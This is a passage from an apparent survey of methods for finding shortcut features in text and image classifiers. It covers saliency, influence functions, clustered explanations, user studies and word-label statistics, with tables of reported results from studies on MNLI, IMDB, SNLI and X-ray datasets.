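They applied this to a RoBERTa classifier for MNLI and used ANLI, a harder inference dataset, as the second dataset. When the hypothesis contained "never", the classifier predicted contradiction for 80% of the ANLI pairs, and its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that suits uneven labels) was 9 points lower than on ANLI as a whole. For "not", the figures were 55% and 56 points. They also report a pattern new to them, in which "soon" led to "neutral" 64% of the time.

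Labels from a second dataset show where a pattern does harm, which Wang and colleagues' subtraction can't. The check on the original dataset is weaker because it measures only how often the classifier was right when it predicted the pattern's label for a text containing the pattern. A classifier with 90% accuracy would score near 90% for most words, whether or not they correlated with the label. Finding out whether "soon" correlates with "neutral" in MNLI would require counting the labels of all the pairs that contain it.

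### Highlighting words in influential training examples

Unlike saliency scores, influence scores identify training examples, but a person has to guess which words made an example influential. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore propose training-feature attribution, which scores the words inside influential training examples.

A training example's influence on a prediction depends on its gradient, which in turn depends on its words. The influence score I therefore has a slope with respect to the embedding of each token in the training example xᵢ:

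∇ₓᵢ I(z_test, xᵢ, yᵢ)

If the slope for a token is large, a small change to its embedding would greatly change the training example's effect on the test prediction. The highlighted word doesn't have to appear in the test text, whereas ordinary saliency can score only words that do.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give a case with an exact answer. A linear model learns the rule y = x₁ + x₂ from points that lie on the first axis, except one at (0, c). For a test point (0, t), the entire prediction comes from the second coordinate of that one training point. Ordinary influence identifies the point, and training-feature attribution also identifies the coordinate. In their image experiments, the regions highlighted in a training image depended on the test image. For a training photo containing a person and a dog, the person was most influential for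 a test photo of a person, and the dog for a test photo of a dog. A summary of the whole dataset would therefore need highlights for many test inputs.

For each of 100 IMDB test reviews, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the 500 training reviews ranked highest by influence and the 500 ranked lowest. They extracted the highest-scoring word from each of these training reviews and listed the five most frequent. One variant retrieves training reviews by their similarity to the test review in the model's internal representations, instead of using influence functions. Another trains a simple word-count classifier to separate the most influential reviews from the least influential, then lists the words with the largest weights.

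In one experiment on natural language inference, BERT was trained on 10,000 MNLI pairs and examined on HANS pairs that it wrongly labelled as entailment. Highlights on a HANS pair can't expose lexical overlap, but most MNLI training pairs contain some words that don't overlap. The test was therefore counted as a success when the top word in a training pair occurred in both of its sentences.

| Method | IMDB: a number from 1 to 10 in the top five | HANS: top training word occurs in both sentences |
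|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient on the test text | 64% | – |
| Integrated gradients on the test text | 78% | – |
| Relative influence alone | 0% | 32.0% |
| Relative influence and gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| Relative influence and integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Relative influence and word-count classifier | 48% | – |
| Similarity and gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Similarity and integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
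| Similarity and word-count classifier | 99% | – |

The highest figures in both columns, 99% and 80.9%, come from similarity. The best figures from influence functions are 98% and 39.5%. The 0% for influence alone is less serious than it looks, because that method gives every word in an influential review the same weight, so its top five words were probably common ones such as "the".

No combination was best on both tasks. Similarity with integrated gradients did best on HANS but found fewer ratings than a plain gradient on the test review. Someone who didn't already know the shortcut would have had no way to choose between them.

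The IMDB figures also depend on a favourable test set, because all 100 test reviews contained a rating. Ebert and colleagues found numeric ratings in at least 12% of IMDB reviews, so 100 reviews drawn at random would include only about 12. A method that found nearly every rating would then list one for only about an eighth of the reviews, and whatever mattered in the other reviews could rank above ratings. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that building a suitable test set is the biggest challenge for this approach. They also tried two statistics that use only the training data. One ranked a single number among its top five words, and the other ranked ratings only among its top ten. They note that the comparison is unfair, because those statistics didn't benefit from a set of reviews selected for their ratings.

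The HANS result has a different weakness. Training pairs that resemble a HANS pair probably have high overlap too. If so, almost any highlighted word would count as a success. Influence alone, without highlights, raised the rate from 16.7% to 32.0%. There is no such figure for similarity alone, so we can't tell how much of the 80.9% is due to the highlights.

### Checking the candidates

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then applied their methods to two datasets without knowing what they would find. One contains 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They combined explanations of the tweets that BERT misclassified and left out words from a hate-speech lexicon. Integrated gradients produced ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&". Training-feature attribution produced "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

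Masking "white" changed 33.3% of predictions and masking "trash" changed 5.0%, with the other words and punctuation marks falling in between. Masking a random token changed only 1.8%. This is good evidence that the model relies on these tokens, though masking can disturb a classifier by making the text unfamiliar. For evidence about the data, the paper uses the word-label statistics, which also ranked "is", ".", "trash" and "the" highly. It doesn't mention "white" there, though masking that word had by far the largest effect on predictions.

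The other dataset, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The most influential training examples for BERT's mistakes often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" When the researchers changed "the same as" to "different from" in these questions, every answer should have reversed, but only 23% of the predictions changed. Rewording the questions as "Are X and Y the same?" should have changed no answers, but 10% of the predictions changed.

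The classifier clearly handles such questions badly, a weakness that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found by combining explanations and confirmed by changing the inputs. But as they note, the form of the question doesn't correlate with either answer in BoolQ, so it isn't a shortcut by their definition.

### Comparing influence scores with a suspected feature

If someone already suspects a feature, they can test whether influential examples tend to have it. The curve that Han and colleagues fitted for lexical overlap in 2020 is

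overlap = a + bs + cs²

where s is a training pair's influence in standard deviations from the mean, and c is the coefficient that was larger for test pairs from HANS than for ordinary MNLI pairs. For a training pair five standard deviations from the mean, the squared term adds about 8 percentage points of overlap with the average c for HANS, and less than 2 points with the average for MNLI.

Because s is squared, c can't show which label the overlap favours. The average c was 0.00328 for HANS pairs that the model labelled as entailment and 0.00330 for those it labelled as non-entailment. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model still detected the overlap when it predicted non-entailment.

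A simpler explanation is that influential training pairs tend to resemble the test pair. When the researchers added a negation to HANS hypotheses, the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027, while the coefficient for overlap fell. If resemblance is enough to produce a positive coefficient, a positive coefficient for overlap does not show that the model used overlap to choose the label.

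Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, make a cleaner comparison by holding the label constant. In their toy task, BERT must tell short texts from long ones, but 90% of the short texts begin with token A and 90% of the long ones with token B. They took a typical long text that began with B and measured the influence of the other long texts on it. On a scale from −1 to 1, those that began with B scored 0.15 higher on average than those that began with A. Both groups were long texts, so they attribute the difference to the model's use of the first token.

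Their influence score is the cosine similarity between two gradients. They show that when the gradients include only the final-layer weights for the label, the score equals the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two texts. In that case, a difference between the groups shows that the model represents the first token, but the model could do so without relying on that token. This comparison and the regression also require knowing which training examples have the feature, and anyone who knows that can count how often the feature occurs with each label.

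### Clustering explanations

Clustering doesn't require naming a feature in advance. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced one such method, SpRAy, for images in 2019. It computes a map for each image by layer-wise relevance propagation and groups similar maps, so that images classified for similar reasons should end up together. They describe a watermark that appeared in about 20% of the horse photos in a standard training set and could be used by a classifier to recognise horses.

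In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) point out that SpRAy groups maps mainly by position. If the watermark appeared in different corners, its maps would probably form several clusters instead of one.

Local explanations are easier to combine for text, because "10" is the same vocabulary item wherever it occurs. Ebert and colleagues represent each text by a vector with one entry per vocabulary item. They keep the text's five highest saliency scores, set all other entries to zero and scale the vector to length 1. The k-means algorithm then divides the texts into a chosen number of clusters.

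They first tested this on SST-2 with a planted shortcut, a pair of nonsense tokens that determined the label. They then tested it on IMDB by clustering 2,500 test reviews that BERT had classified as negative, 245 of which contained a numeric rating. In the table, precision is the share of a cluster's texts that contain the shortcut, and recall is the share of all texts with the shortcut that are in the cluster. The figures are for whichever cluster had the highest precision.

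| Representation | Planted pair: precision | Planted pair: recall | IMDB ratings: precision | IMDB ratings: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency by word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Saliency-weighted embeddings | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| BERT's final representation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Average embedding | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Words weighted by association with predicted label | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

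On IMDB, saliency was the only information that helped much. About 10% of the 2,500 reviews had a rating, so a precision of 0.12 is little better than chance. The successful cluster was easy to interpret because its top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". When it missed a review with a rating, that review usually had at most one digit among its five highest-scoring words, so the clustering could hardly have grouped it with the others.

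This result is more convincing than the 99% from similarity and a word-count classifier because these reviews were not selected for containing ratings. The main requirement is a reliable saliency method. The L2 norm suits BERT, but clusters based on integrated gradients did poorly on the same task.

Ebert and colleagues also found a pattern in the Wikipedia comments that few people would have thought to look for. A plot of the saliency vectors showed a dense group of non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:" followed by a page title. These automatically generated comments make up almost 1% of the training data and more than 1% of the test data. A classifier learns little about toxic language from them, and they slightly inflate its test accuracy.

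Such clusters can't reveal every shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors omit word order, position and text length. The vectors also don't record which sentence of a pair a word came from, so the clusters would miss lexical overlap between the two sentences.

### Image segments and concepts in 2025 and 2026

Hinns and Martens solve SpRAy's position problem by using a segmentation model to label parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "hooves", and averaging the saliency for each label over many images. They trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras and added a watermark to a random corner of some zebra photos. The watermark stood out in the averages once 15% of the zebra training photos had one. Adding watermarks to the test photos had little effect on accuracy until that share passed 25%.

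Average saliency was therefore more sensitive than accuracy to what the model relied on. But the researchers had themselves put "watermark" on the list of segments, and every test photo they explained had a watermark. A text version could average scores over categories such as ratings, names and negations, but it would have the same limitation.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) add a significance test in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They compare three image classifiers: the one they want to audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as gender. For each classifier, they rank the regions of the images by average importance. They then correlate the audited classifier's ranking with the attribute classifier's, controlling for the balanced classifier's ranking. To get a p-value, they shuffle the regions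 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled rankings correlate as strongly.

In one experiment, the audited model learned to recognise blond hair from training data containing 4,975 blond women, 25 other women, 25 blond men and 4,975 other men. The correlation was 0.96 for a standard image network, and it fell as the researchers added blond men and women with other hair colours. The p-value is harder to interpret because neighbouring regions of an image tend to have similar scores, so shuffling them separately can make a chance match look rarer than it is. More importantly, the test measures the similarity of two models' rankings, not the association between gender and blond hair in the training data. Anyone with the labels that the method requires can calculate that association directly, and the odds ratio is about 39,600.

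The study is also relevant to Han and Tsvetkov's comparison because it shows that a model can represent an attribute without relying on it as a shortcut. A simple classifier could predict gender from the balanced model's internal representations almost as well as from the audited model's, even though the audited model was much less accurate for its worst-served group.

In 2026, Kowal and colleagues summed influence scores within groups of training examples for language models. Each group contained the examples that activated one feature of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. To measure influence on a concept, they replaced the test gradient in the usual formula with the gradient of v · a(x), where a(x) is the model's internal state and v is the concept's direction.

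One fine-tuned model responded to a question about revenge with advice on using a weapon. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest totals to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Influence on the concept "evil" was highest for groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups and retraining also changed the model's behaviour more when the groups were ranked by their influence on the concept.

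With automatic grouping, researchers don't have to guess what a list of training examples has in common. However, a group can have a large total because it contains many examples. The researchers already had labels for which half of the data was harmful, so the study could show that most of the leading groups' influence came from harmful examples. For a text classifier, choosing "contains a rating" as the concept would also assume the answer the analysis is supposed to find.

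### From a pattern in explanations to a count

However many predictions we explain, the model's behavior can still differ from the patterns in its data. In the earlier example, 38 of the 40 reviews with a high rating were positive in dataset A, compared with 20 of 40 in dataset B. If a BERT classifier already treats "8/10" as praise, the rating could get a high saliency score in all 40 reviews in either dataset, so the average score wouldn't distinguish A from B.

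The true labels would show the difference. A classifier that follows the rating gets 2 of the 40 reviews wrong in dataset A and 20 in dataset B. These errors are the counterexamples, and finding them requires only the labels and a definition of "high rating".

How a feature is defined matters as much as the labels. Ebert and colleagues' cluster suggests the feature "contains a numeric rating", but they found that such ratings are evenly divided between positive and negative IMDB reviews. That feature's odds ratio is therefore close to 1, and someone who counted all the ratings together would conclude that there was no correlation. The odds ratio for a high rating, however, is about 83. The cluster contained mostly low ratings because Ebert and colleagues had selected reviews that the model classified as negative. They found the high ratings by repeating the analysis on positive ones.

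For a BERT-size classifier, clustering L2 scores is the most promising of these methods for suggesting possible shortcuts to check in the training data, at least when the shortcut consists of particular words. It takes one backward pass per text, and it revealed the ratings without a specially chosen test set. A developer could then write a search pattern for each cluster, separate variants that might favour different labels, and count the labels of the matching training texts.

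## Can users find a shortcut they do not already suspect?

Averages and clusters shorten the list of things to check, but a person still has to notice that something is wrong with a highlighted word or an influential example. This is much easier for someone who already suspects a particular shortcut. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on film ratings can pick reviews that contain one, choose the label that the rating should favour and check whether the rating gets a high saliency score. Without that suspicion, the developer doesn't know which reviews to open, which label to explain or which highlighted words to worry about.

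Most successful demonstrations have confirmed a shortcut that researchers already suspected. Han and colleagues knew about lexical overlap before they looked for it among influential examples, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested their methods on reviews that all contained ratings. Researchers sometimes find something unexpected, like the "redirect talk:" comments that Ebert and colleagues noticed. But finding one shortcut doesn't show how many others they missed. To measure that, researchers have to plant a shortcut without telling the people who are looking.

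### A tag, stripes and a blur

The most detailed test of this kind uses images. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag on the X-rays. They trained classifiers on three tasks: estimating an age group from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and recognising dog breeds. They planted a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

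To check that a model relied on the planted signal, they calculated a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and the model assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured the fraction of predictions that switched to the class that had the signal in training. A model that scored above 0.85 counted as a shortcut model. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

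They then compared the two kinds of model on three measures:

- Known-signal detection is the similarity between a shortcut model's explanation of an image with the signal and an ideal explanation that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern is the similarity between the two models' explanations of images without the signal. A high value is bad, because a user who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
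- False alarm is the similarity between the two models' explanations of images with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model would seem to rely on the signal too.

For highlighted images, they used a standard index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Tag: gradient | Tag: SmoothGrad | Tag: integrated gradients | Blur: gradient | Blur: SmoothGrad | Blur: integrated gradients |
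|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

All three methods could highlight the tag when it was in the image, and Adebayo and colleagues report similar findings for the stripes. None of the methods worked well for the blur. Even for the tag, a highlight was weak evidence that the model relied on it. On the dog images, the plain gradient's similarity to the ideal explanation was 0.71 for the shortcut model and 0.76 for the normal model, which didn't use the tag.

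The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown signal, yet values between 0.24 and 0.39 mean that the two models' explanations looked quite different. The conclusion is still reasonable, because an engineer with only one model has no second set of explanations to compare. An engineer with both sets would see that they differed but couldn't tell that a tag was responsible, because the images had no tag.

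For influence functions, they measured the share of top-ranked training images with the same label as the test image. When the test image contained the signal, this share was higher for the shortcut model than for the normal one. When the signal was absent, they found no significant difference. They warn that the higher share could make a shortcut model look more trustworthy, since people expect a good model to learn about a class from examples of that class. To save computation, they calculated influence on a linear model trained to imitate the network, so the result is only indirect evidence about influence functions on the network.

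### What 200 participants concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible shortcuts.

Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad highlights, influential training images or the results of TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that someone has defined with example images. The table shows the median ratings:

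| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: shortcut model | Told: normal model | Told: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV results gave the shortcut model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods helped uninformed users detect the shortcut. Even with informed users, TCAV can test a concept only after someone has thought of it.

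The median ratings are slightly more favourable than that conclusion. Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the shortcut model one point lower than the normal one, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. Influential images didn't help people tell the two models apart. But a low rating doesn't show that a participant had identified the shortcut, which a developer would need to do to fix it.

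### Finding planted words in film reviews

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a smaller study on text, in which participants had to name the shortcut. They made three versions of the IMDB training reviews, each with a different shortcut. The first added neutral adjectives such as "regular" and "mysterious" to positive reviews, and the second replaced the names in positive reviews with six common first names. In the third, male pronouns appeared only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. None of these words predicted the label in the test reviews.

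The participants were nine graduate students who worked on language processing or machine learning. Each completed three tasks, with a different explanation method and a different kind of planted word each time. For each task, they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified, and they could type in new text to see how the model responded.

| Method | Planted words identified | Matched to the right label | Average queries to the model | Average minutes |
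|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative influence | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Participants who had only a list of influential reviews mostly gave up early. Highlighting words in those reviews, as training-feature attribution does, raised the success rate more than tenfold. The advantage of training-feature attribution over integrated gradients is less certain, because only nine people used each method and some may have had easier words to find.

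These results look better than those of Adebayo and colleagues, but the participants had an easier task. They knew that there was a shortcut and that it consisted of specific words associated with a label, and they could test a guess immediately. The uninformed participants in the image study had to decide whether anything was wrong. The two studies are therefore compatible. Explanations can help experts identify a shortcut once they know roughly what to look for, even if they rarely reveal one to people who don't already suspect it.

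Even with the best method, participants failed to identify more than half of the planted words. Because every model had a shortcut, the study couldn't measure how often people would report a shortcut in a model without one.

### When the input lacks the shortcut

A rare shortcut is easy to miss because most texts don't contain it. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) removed every negative sentence containing "movie" from the SST sentiment data, so that the word always went with a positive label. A BERT classifier trained on the rest was only 47.5% accurate on test sentences with "movie", no better than guessing. In their examples, integrated gradients made the problem easy to see, but only in sentences that contained the word.

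Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained "movie". At that rate, someone who read explanations of 20 random sentences would have about an even chance of seeing the word, and would need to read about 90 for a 95% chance. Idahl and colleagues criticise user studies that show people only examples affected by the shortcut, because developers can't select those examples without already knowing what the shortcut is. By comparison, at least 12% of IMDB reviews contain a numeric rating, so 20 random reviews would have more than a 90% chance of including one.

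A shortcut's absence can also cause the mistake a developer is trying to explain. Bacha and George trained an image classifier to distinguish sheep from cows. The training images of sheep had a red square in the corner, but the test images did not. The classifier often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image, mainly highlighted the sheep, and it could not have highlighted the missing square.

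Training-feature attribution did highlight the square in the most influential training image. The highlight is the useful evidence, because if all the training sheep had a square, as the description suggests, any influential sheep image would have contained one. In a further test, the highlight became stronger as Bacha and George increased the share of training images with a square. This is a promising way to find shortcuts, because a user could notice the square without having thought of it first.

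A text classifier could make a similar mistake. If positive training reviews nearly always ended with a high rating, it might label a favourable review without a rating as negative. Word scores for that review could not include "8/10", because the review doesn't contain it, but highlights in influential training reviews could. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' ratings experiment didn't test this case.

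Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also note that a user without prior knowledge would have to inspect many highlighted images, because a model's explanations can look sensible whenever the shortcut is absent. Their study compares methods for correcting image classifiers, so it doesn't replicate the work of Adebayo and colleagues. But they did try using SpRAy, which clusters explanations, in place of human labels for the shortcut. It worked poorly when features were complex or group sizes were very uneven. In some of their datasets, only 8 of 800 training images came from a given minority group.

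### How people read highlighted words

People can also misread a highlight when the shortcut is visible. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences each, with words shaded in different strengths of red. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a sentiment model. The shading was random, so any consistent effect of the words themselves on the ratings had to come from the readers.

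Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But workers also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and to strongly positive or negative words. They gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences. Word length also affected the ratings in a German study with a fact-checking task and in a third study that used real integrated-gradients scores. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

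These biases could make shortcuts harder to notice. A film rating such as "8" is short, and many shortcuts have little obvious connection to the label, so people who judge a highlight by whether it makes sense to them will tend to dismiss the words that could expose a shortcut. One worker rated a red full stop only 3 because they saw no reason for it to matter, but masking full stops changed 12% of predictions in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' tweet classifier.

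A highlight on a neighbouring word can also change how people read a score. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), 100 workers rated the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. With random shading, a word tended to seem more important if the word before it was darker and belonged to the same phrase, as "New" does in "New York". An unrelated neighbour had the opposite effect. The pattern differed somewhat with real SHAP scores, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict. Both studies tested the general public, and developers may read highlights more carefully.

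Highlights may seem useful even when they contain no information about the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people had to detect deceptive texts with help from a model. LIME highlights improved their decisions, but so did highlights on random words. Better decisions are therefore poor evidence that people have learned what the model relies on.

### Showing people the whole model

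If single predictions give people too little information, a summary of the whole model might work better. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with classifiers that distinguish real hotel reviews from fake ones. People are about 60% accurate at this, compared with 90% for BERT, so they have few preconceptions about which words matter.

Participants guessed the model's prediction for each review and then edited the text to lower the model's confidence, without changing the opinion of the hotel. They could see the effect of each edit immediately. Some participants also saw highlights during the 20 practice reviews, but nobody saw any during the 10 test reviews.

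In the test, neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped people lower BERT's confidence more than practice without explanations did. People did better if the researchers had trained a linear model to imitate BERT and shown them its word weights, along with a list of its strongest words. None of the explanations clearly helped people predict BERT's output. Participants didn't have to decide whether a word was a shortcut, but the result suggests that people learn more about a model from a list of words that matter across many texts than from highlights in a few.

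*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) produces such a list automatically. It finds word sequences that are frequent in the training data and closely associated with one of the model's predictions. It then inserts each sequence into texts for which the model is otherwise undecided, and keeps the sequence if the model makes the associated prediction. For example, it found that "because he's" led a film-review classifier to predict "negative". A person can easily recognise this as a shortcut without first finding it in individual reviews. The method recovered every shortcut planted in one dataset, but it can only find shortcuts that are sequences of words.

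A language model can also provide the initial suspicion. Ravuru and Srivastava gave a language model batches of training texts without their labels and asked for surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern. On MNLI, this method rediscovered lexical overlap and negation, although nobody had told the model to look for either. But researchers have written about both since at least 2019, and the model may well have learned about them from that work. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model would find a shortcut nobody has described.

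## What measures a correlation in a dataset and shows that a model uses it?

The direct way to measure a correlation in a dataset is to define a feature that each text either has or lacks, count how often it occurs with each label, and test whether chance could explain the result. If the feature is written as a short program, a computer can check for it in every training example. Finding out whether a classifier relies on the feature takes experiments on the classifier. None of these steps requires saliency or influence scores.

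### Counting words against labels

The simplest features are single words. Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI and MNLI hypotheses by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))]

PMI is zero if the word and the label are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than by chance. Mutual information is the average PMI over all labels and over texts with and without the word. Besides negations, the words most typical of contradictions in SNLI included "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

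Counting can also measure how other features correlate with labels. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses, an odds ratio of about 48. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral.

PMI ignores how often a word occurs, so a word that appears once, in a contradiction, gets the highest possible score for that label. To avoid this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. Gardner and colleagues instead use a z-statistic, which takes the number of occurrences into account:

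z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, which is one third in SNLI. Three invented words show how the measures differ:

| Word | Occurrences | With "contradiction" | PMI (bits) | PMI with 100 added to each count | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
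| A | 10 | 8 | 1.26 | 0.06 | 3.1 |
| B | 1,000 | 700 | 1.07 | 0.88 | 24.6 |
| C | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 14.1 |

Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. Word A fails this test despite having the highest PMI, while word C passes easily. Ordinary words such as "for" counted as artifacts because they passed the test in the same way as word C.

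A high z means that the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the correlation may still be weak. Word C would hardly help a classifier, because 60% of its occurrences have other labels. The test also somewhat overstates the evidence, because it counts each occurrence of a word separately, even when several are in the same text and so must have the same label. For the high ratings in IMDB, z is about 22, but the odds ratio of 83 better measures how strongly such a rating favours the positive label.

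These statistics don't distinguish "Spielberg" from "wonderful". Wang and Culotta try to distinguish such words without editing any text. For each sentence that contains a word, they find the most similar context in a sentence without it and compare the two labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" is positive, and its match, which has "rare" instead of "refreshing", is negative. A phrase about Spielberg's direction and its match about someone named Kevin are both positive. If the labels of matched sentences usually differ, the word probably matters to the sentiment.

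Good matches don't always exist, so Wang and Culotta also trained a second classifier on statistics about the matches, using 200 to 300 words that people had labelled. It scored between 0.66 and 0.82 at ranking genuine words above spurious ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That makes it useful for sorting a long list, but not reliable enough to replace a person's judgement.

### Learning patterns from a grammar

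Single-word statistics can't express a pattern such as "the hypothesis replaces the premise's verb with an incompatible one". Friedman and colleagues search for such patterns with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for splitting phrases into smaller phrases and finally into words, each with a probability. Their method has four steps:

1. Learn the rule probabilities that make the training texts most likely, without looking at the labels.
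2. Find the most probable tree for each text.
3. Treat every complete branch of a tree as a yes-or-no feature and rank these features by their mutual information with the labels.
4. Group the top branches by the grammar symbol at their root and the label they favour, so that "4/10" and "3/10" become one feature.

For sentence pairs, one tree generates both sentences at once. Its leaves are pairs of words, such as "standing/sitting", or a word and a blank where one sentence has an extra word. The grammar's 96 symbols have no names, so the researchers read the members of each group and described them. Some of the results are:

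| Dataset | Pattern | Examples | Training texts | Share with the favoured label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Low rating | 4/10, 3/10 | 429 | 96.8% negative |
| IMDB | Actors and directors | Steven Seagal, Uwe Boll | 174 | 95.5% negative |
| IMDB | Length of time | 30 minutes, 2 hours | 1,412 | 76.7% negative |
| SNLI | Incompatible verb | standing/sitting | 695 | 92.6% contradiction |
| SNLI | Opposite subject | man/woman | 1,235 | 91.1% contradiction |
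| SNLI | Added adjective | (blank)/tall | 1,945 | 72.1% neutral |
| SNLI | Copied verb | walking/walking | 1,326 | 68.4% entailment |

This result is better than those of most attribution-based searches, because each pattern comes with a count and nobody had to choose suitable texts or suspect in advance that ratings were a shortcut. A person still has to decide which patterns are shortcuts. Mentions of a film's length, for example, are an unexpected predictor of a bad review, but complaining that 90 minutes felt long is a legitimate way to express an opinion.

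The method is slow for long sentence pairs because doubling the length of both sentences makes parsing take about 64 times as much work. The researchers therefore kept only pairs whose lengths multiply to less than 225, which covers about 80% of SNLI. Training and parsing on about 64,000 pairs took 12 to 24 hours on four GPUs. The grammar also assumes that one tree can describe both sentences, which suits SNLI's short captions better than sentences with very different structures.

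### Errors on counterexamples

A classifier that relies on a feature should make more mistakes when the feature suggests the wrong label. Gururangan and colleagues ran an early test of this on SNLI. They called a premise-hypothesis pair "hard" if a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got it wrong, and "easy" otherwise. The best of three neural networks they tried scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the network used clues in the hypothesis, but it doesn't show which ones.

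Friedman and colleagues ran the test separately for each pattern, dividing the validation pairs that contain it into supporting examples, which have the label the pattern favours, and counterexamples, which don't. For the incompatible verbs pattern, BERT's accuracy was 99.4% on supporting examples and 55.6% on counterexamples, and RoBERTa's was 98.8% and 66.7%. Both models did worse on the counterexamples for all 12 SNLI patterns in the comparison.

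The 55.6% figure is imprecise because it probably comes from only about a dozen pairs. The training data contain 50 such counterexamples, and the validation set is about a quarter the size of the training set. Counterexamples may also be difficult for unrelated reasons, such as a wrong label or an unusual situation. Friedman and colleagues therefore conclude only that the patterns correlate with whatever the models use.

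How exactly someone defines the feature makes a large difference. The researchers compared the verb pattern with two simpler versions that ignore sentence structure:

| Definition | Training pairs | Contradictions | BERT, supporting examples | BERT, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grammar aligns the two verbs | 695 | 93% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| One verb is anywhere in the premise, the other anywhere in the hypothesis | 1,322 | 84% | 97.8% | 68.2% |
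| The second verb is anywhere in the hypothesis | 13,292 | 46% | 93.1% | 82.6% |

The correlation and the accuracy gap both shrink under the loosest definition, so someone who counted only words in the hypothesis would greatly underestimate the problem.

### Changing the feature and nothing else

Editing a text gives stronger evidence that a model uses a pattern than comparing different texts does, because most of the text stays the same. Friedman and colleagues used their grammar to make three kinds of edit that introduce a pattern without making the label correlated with it correct. For example, the premise "Two black dogs splash around on the beach" neither implies nor contradicts "The dogs are playing with a white ball", but BERT may still predict contradiction because "black" and "white" are opposites.

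| Edit to the hypothesis | Original pairs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
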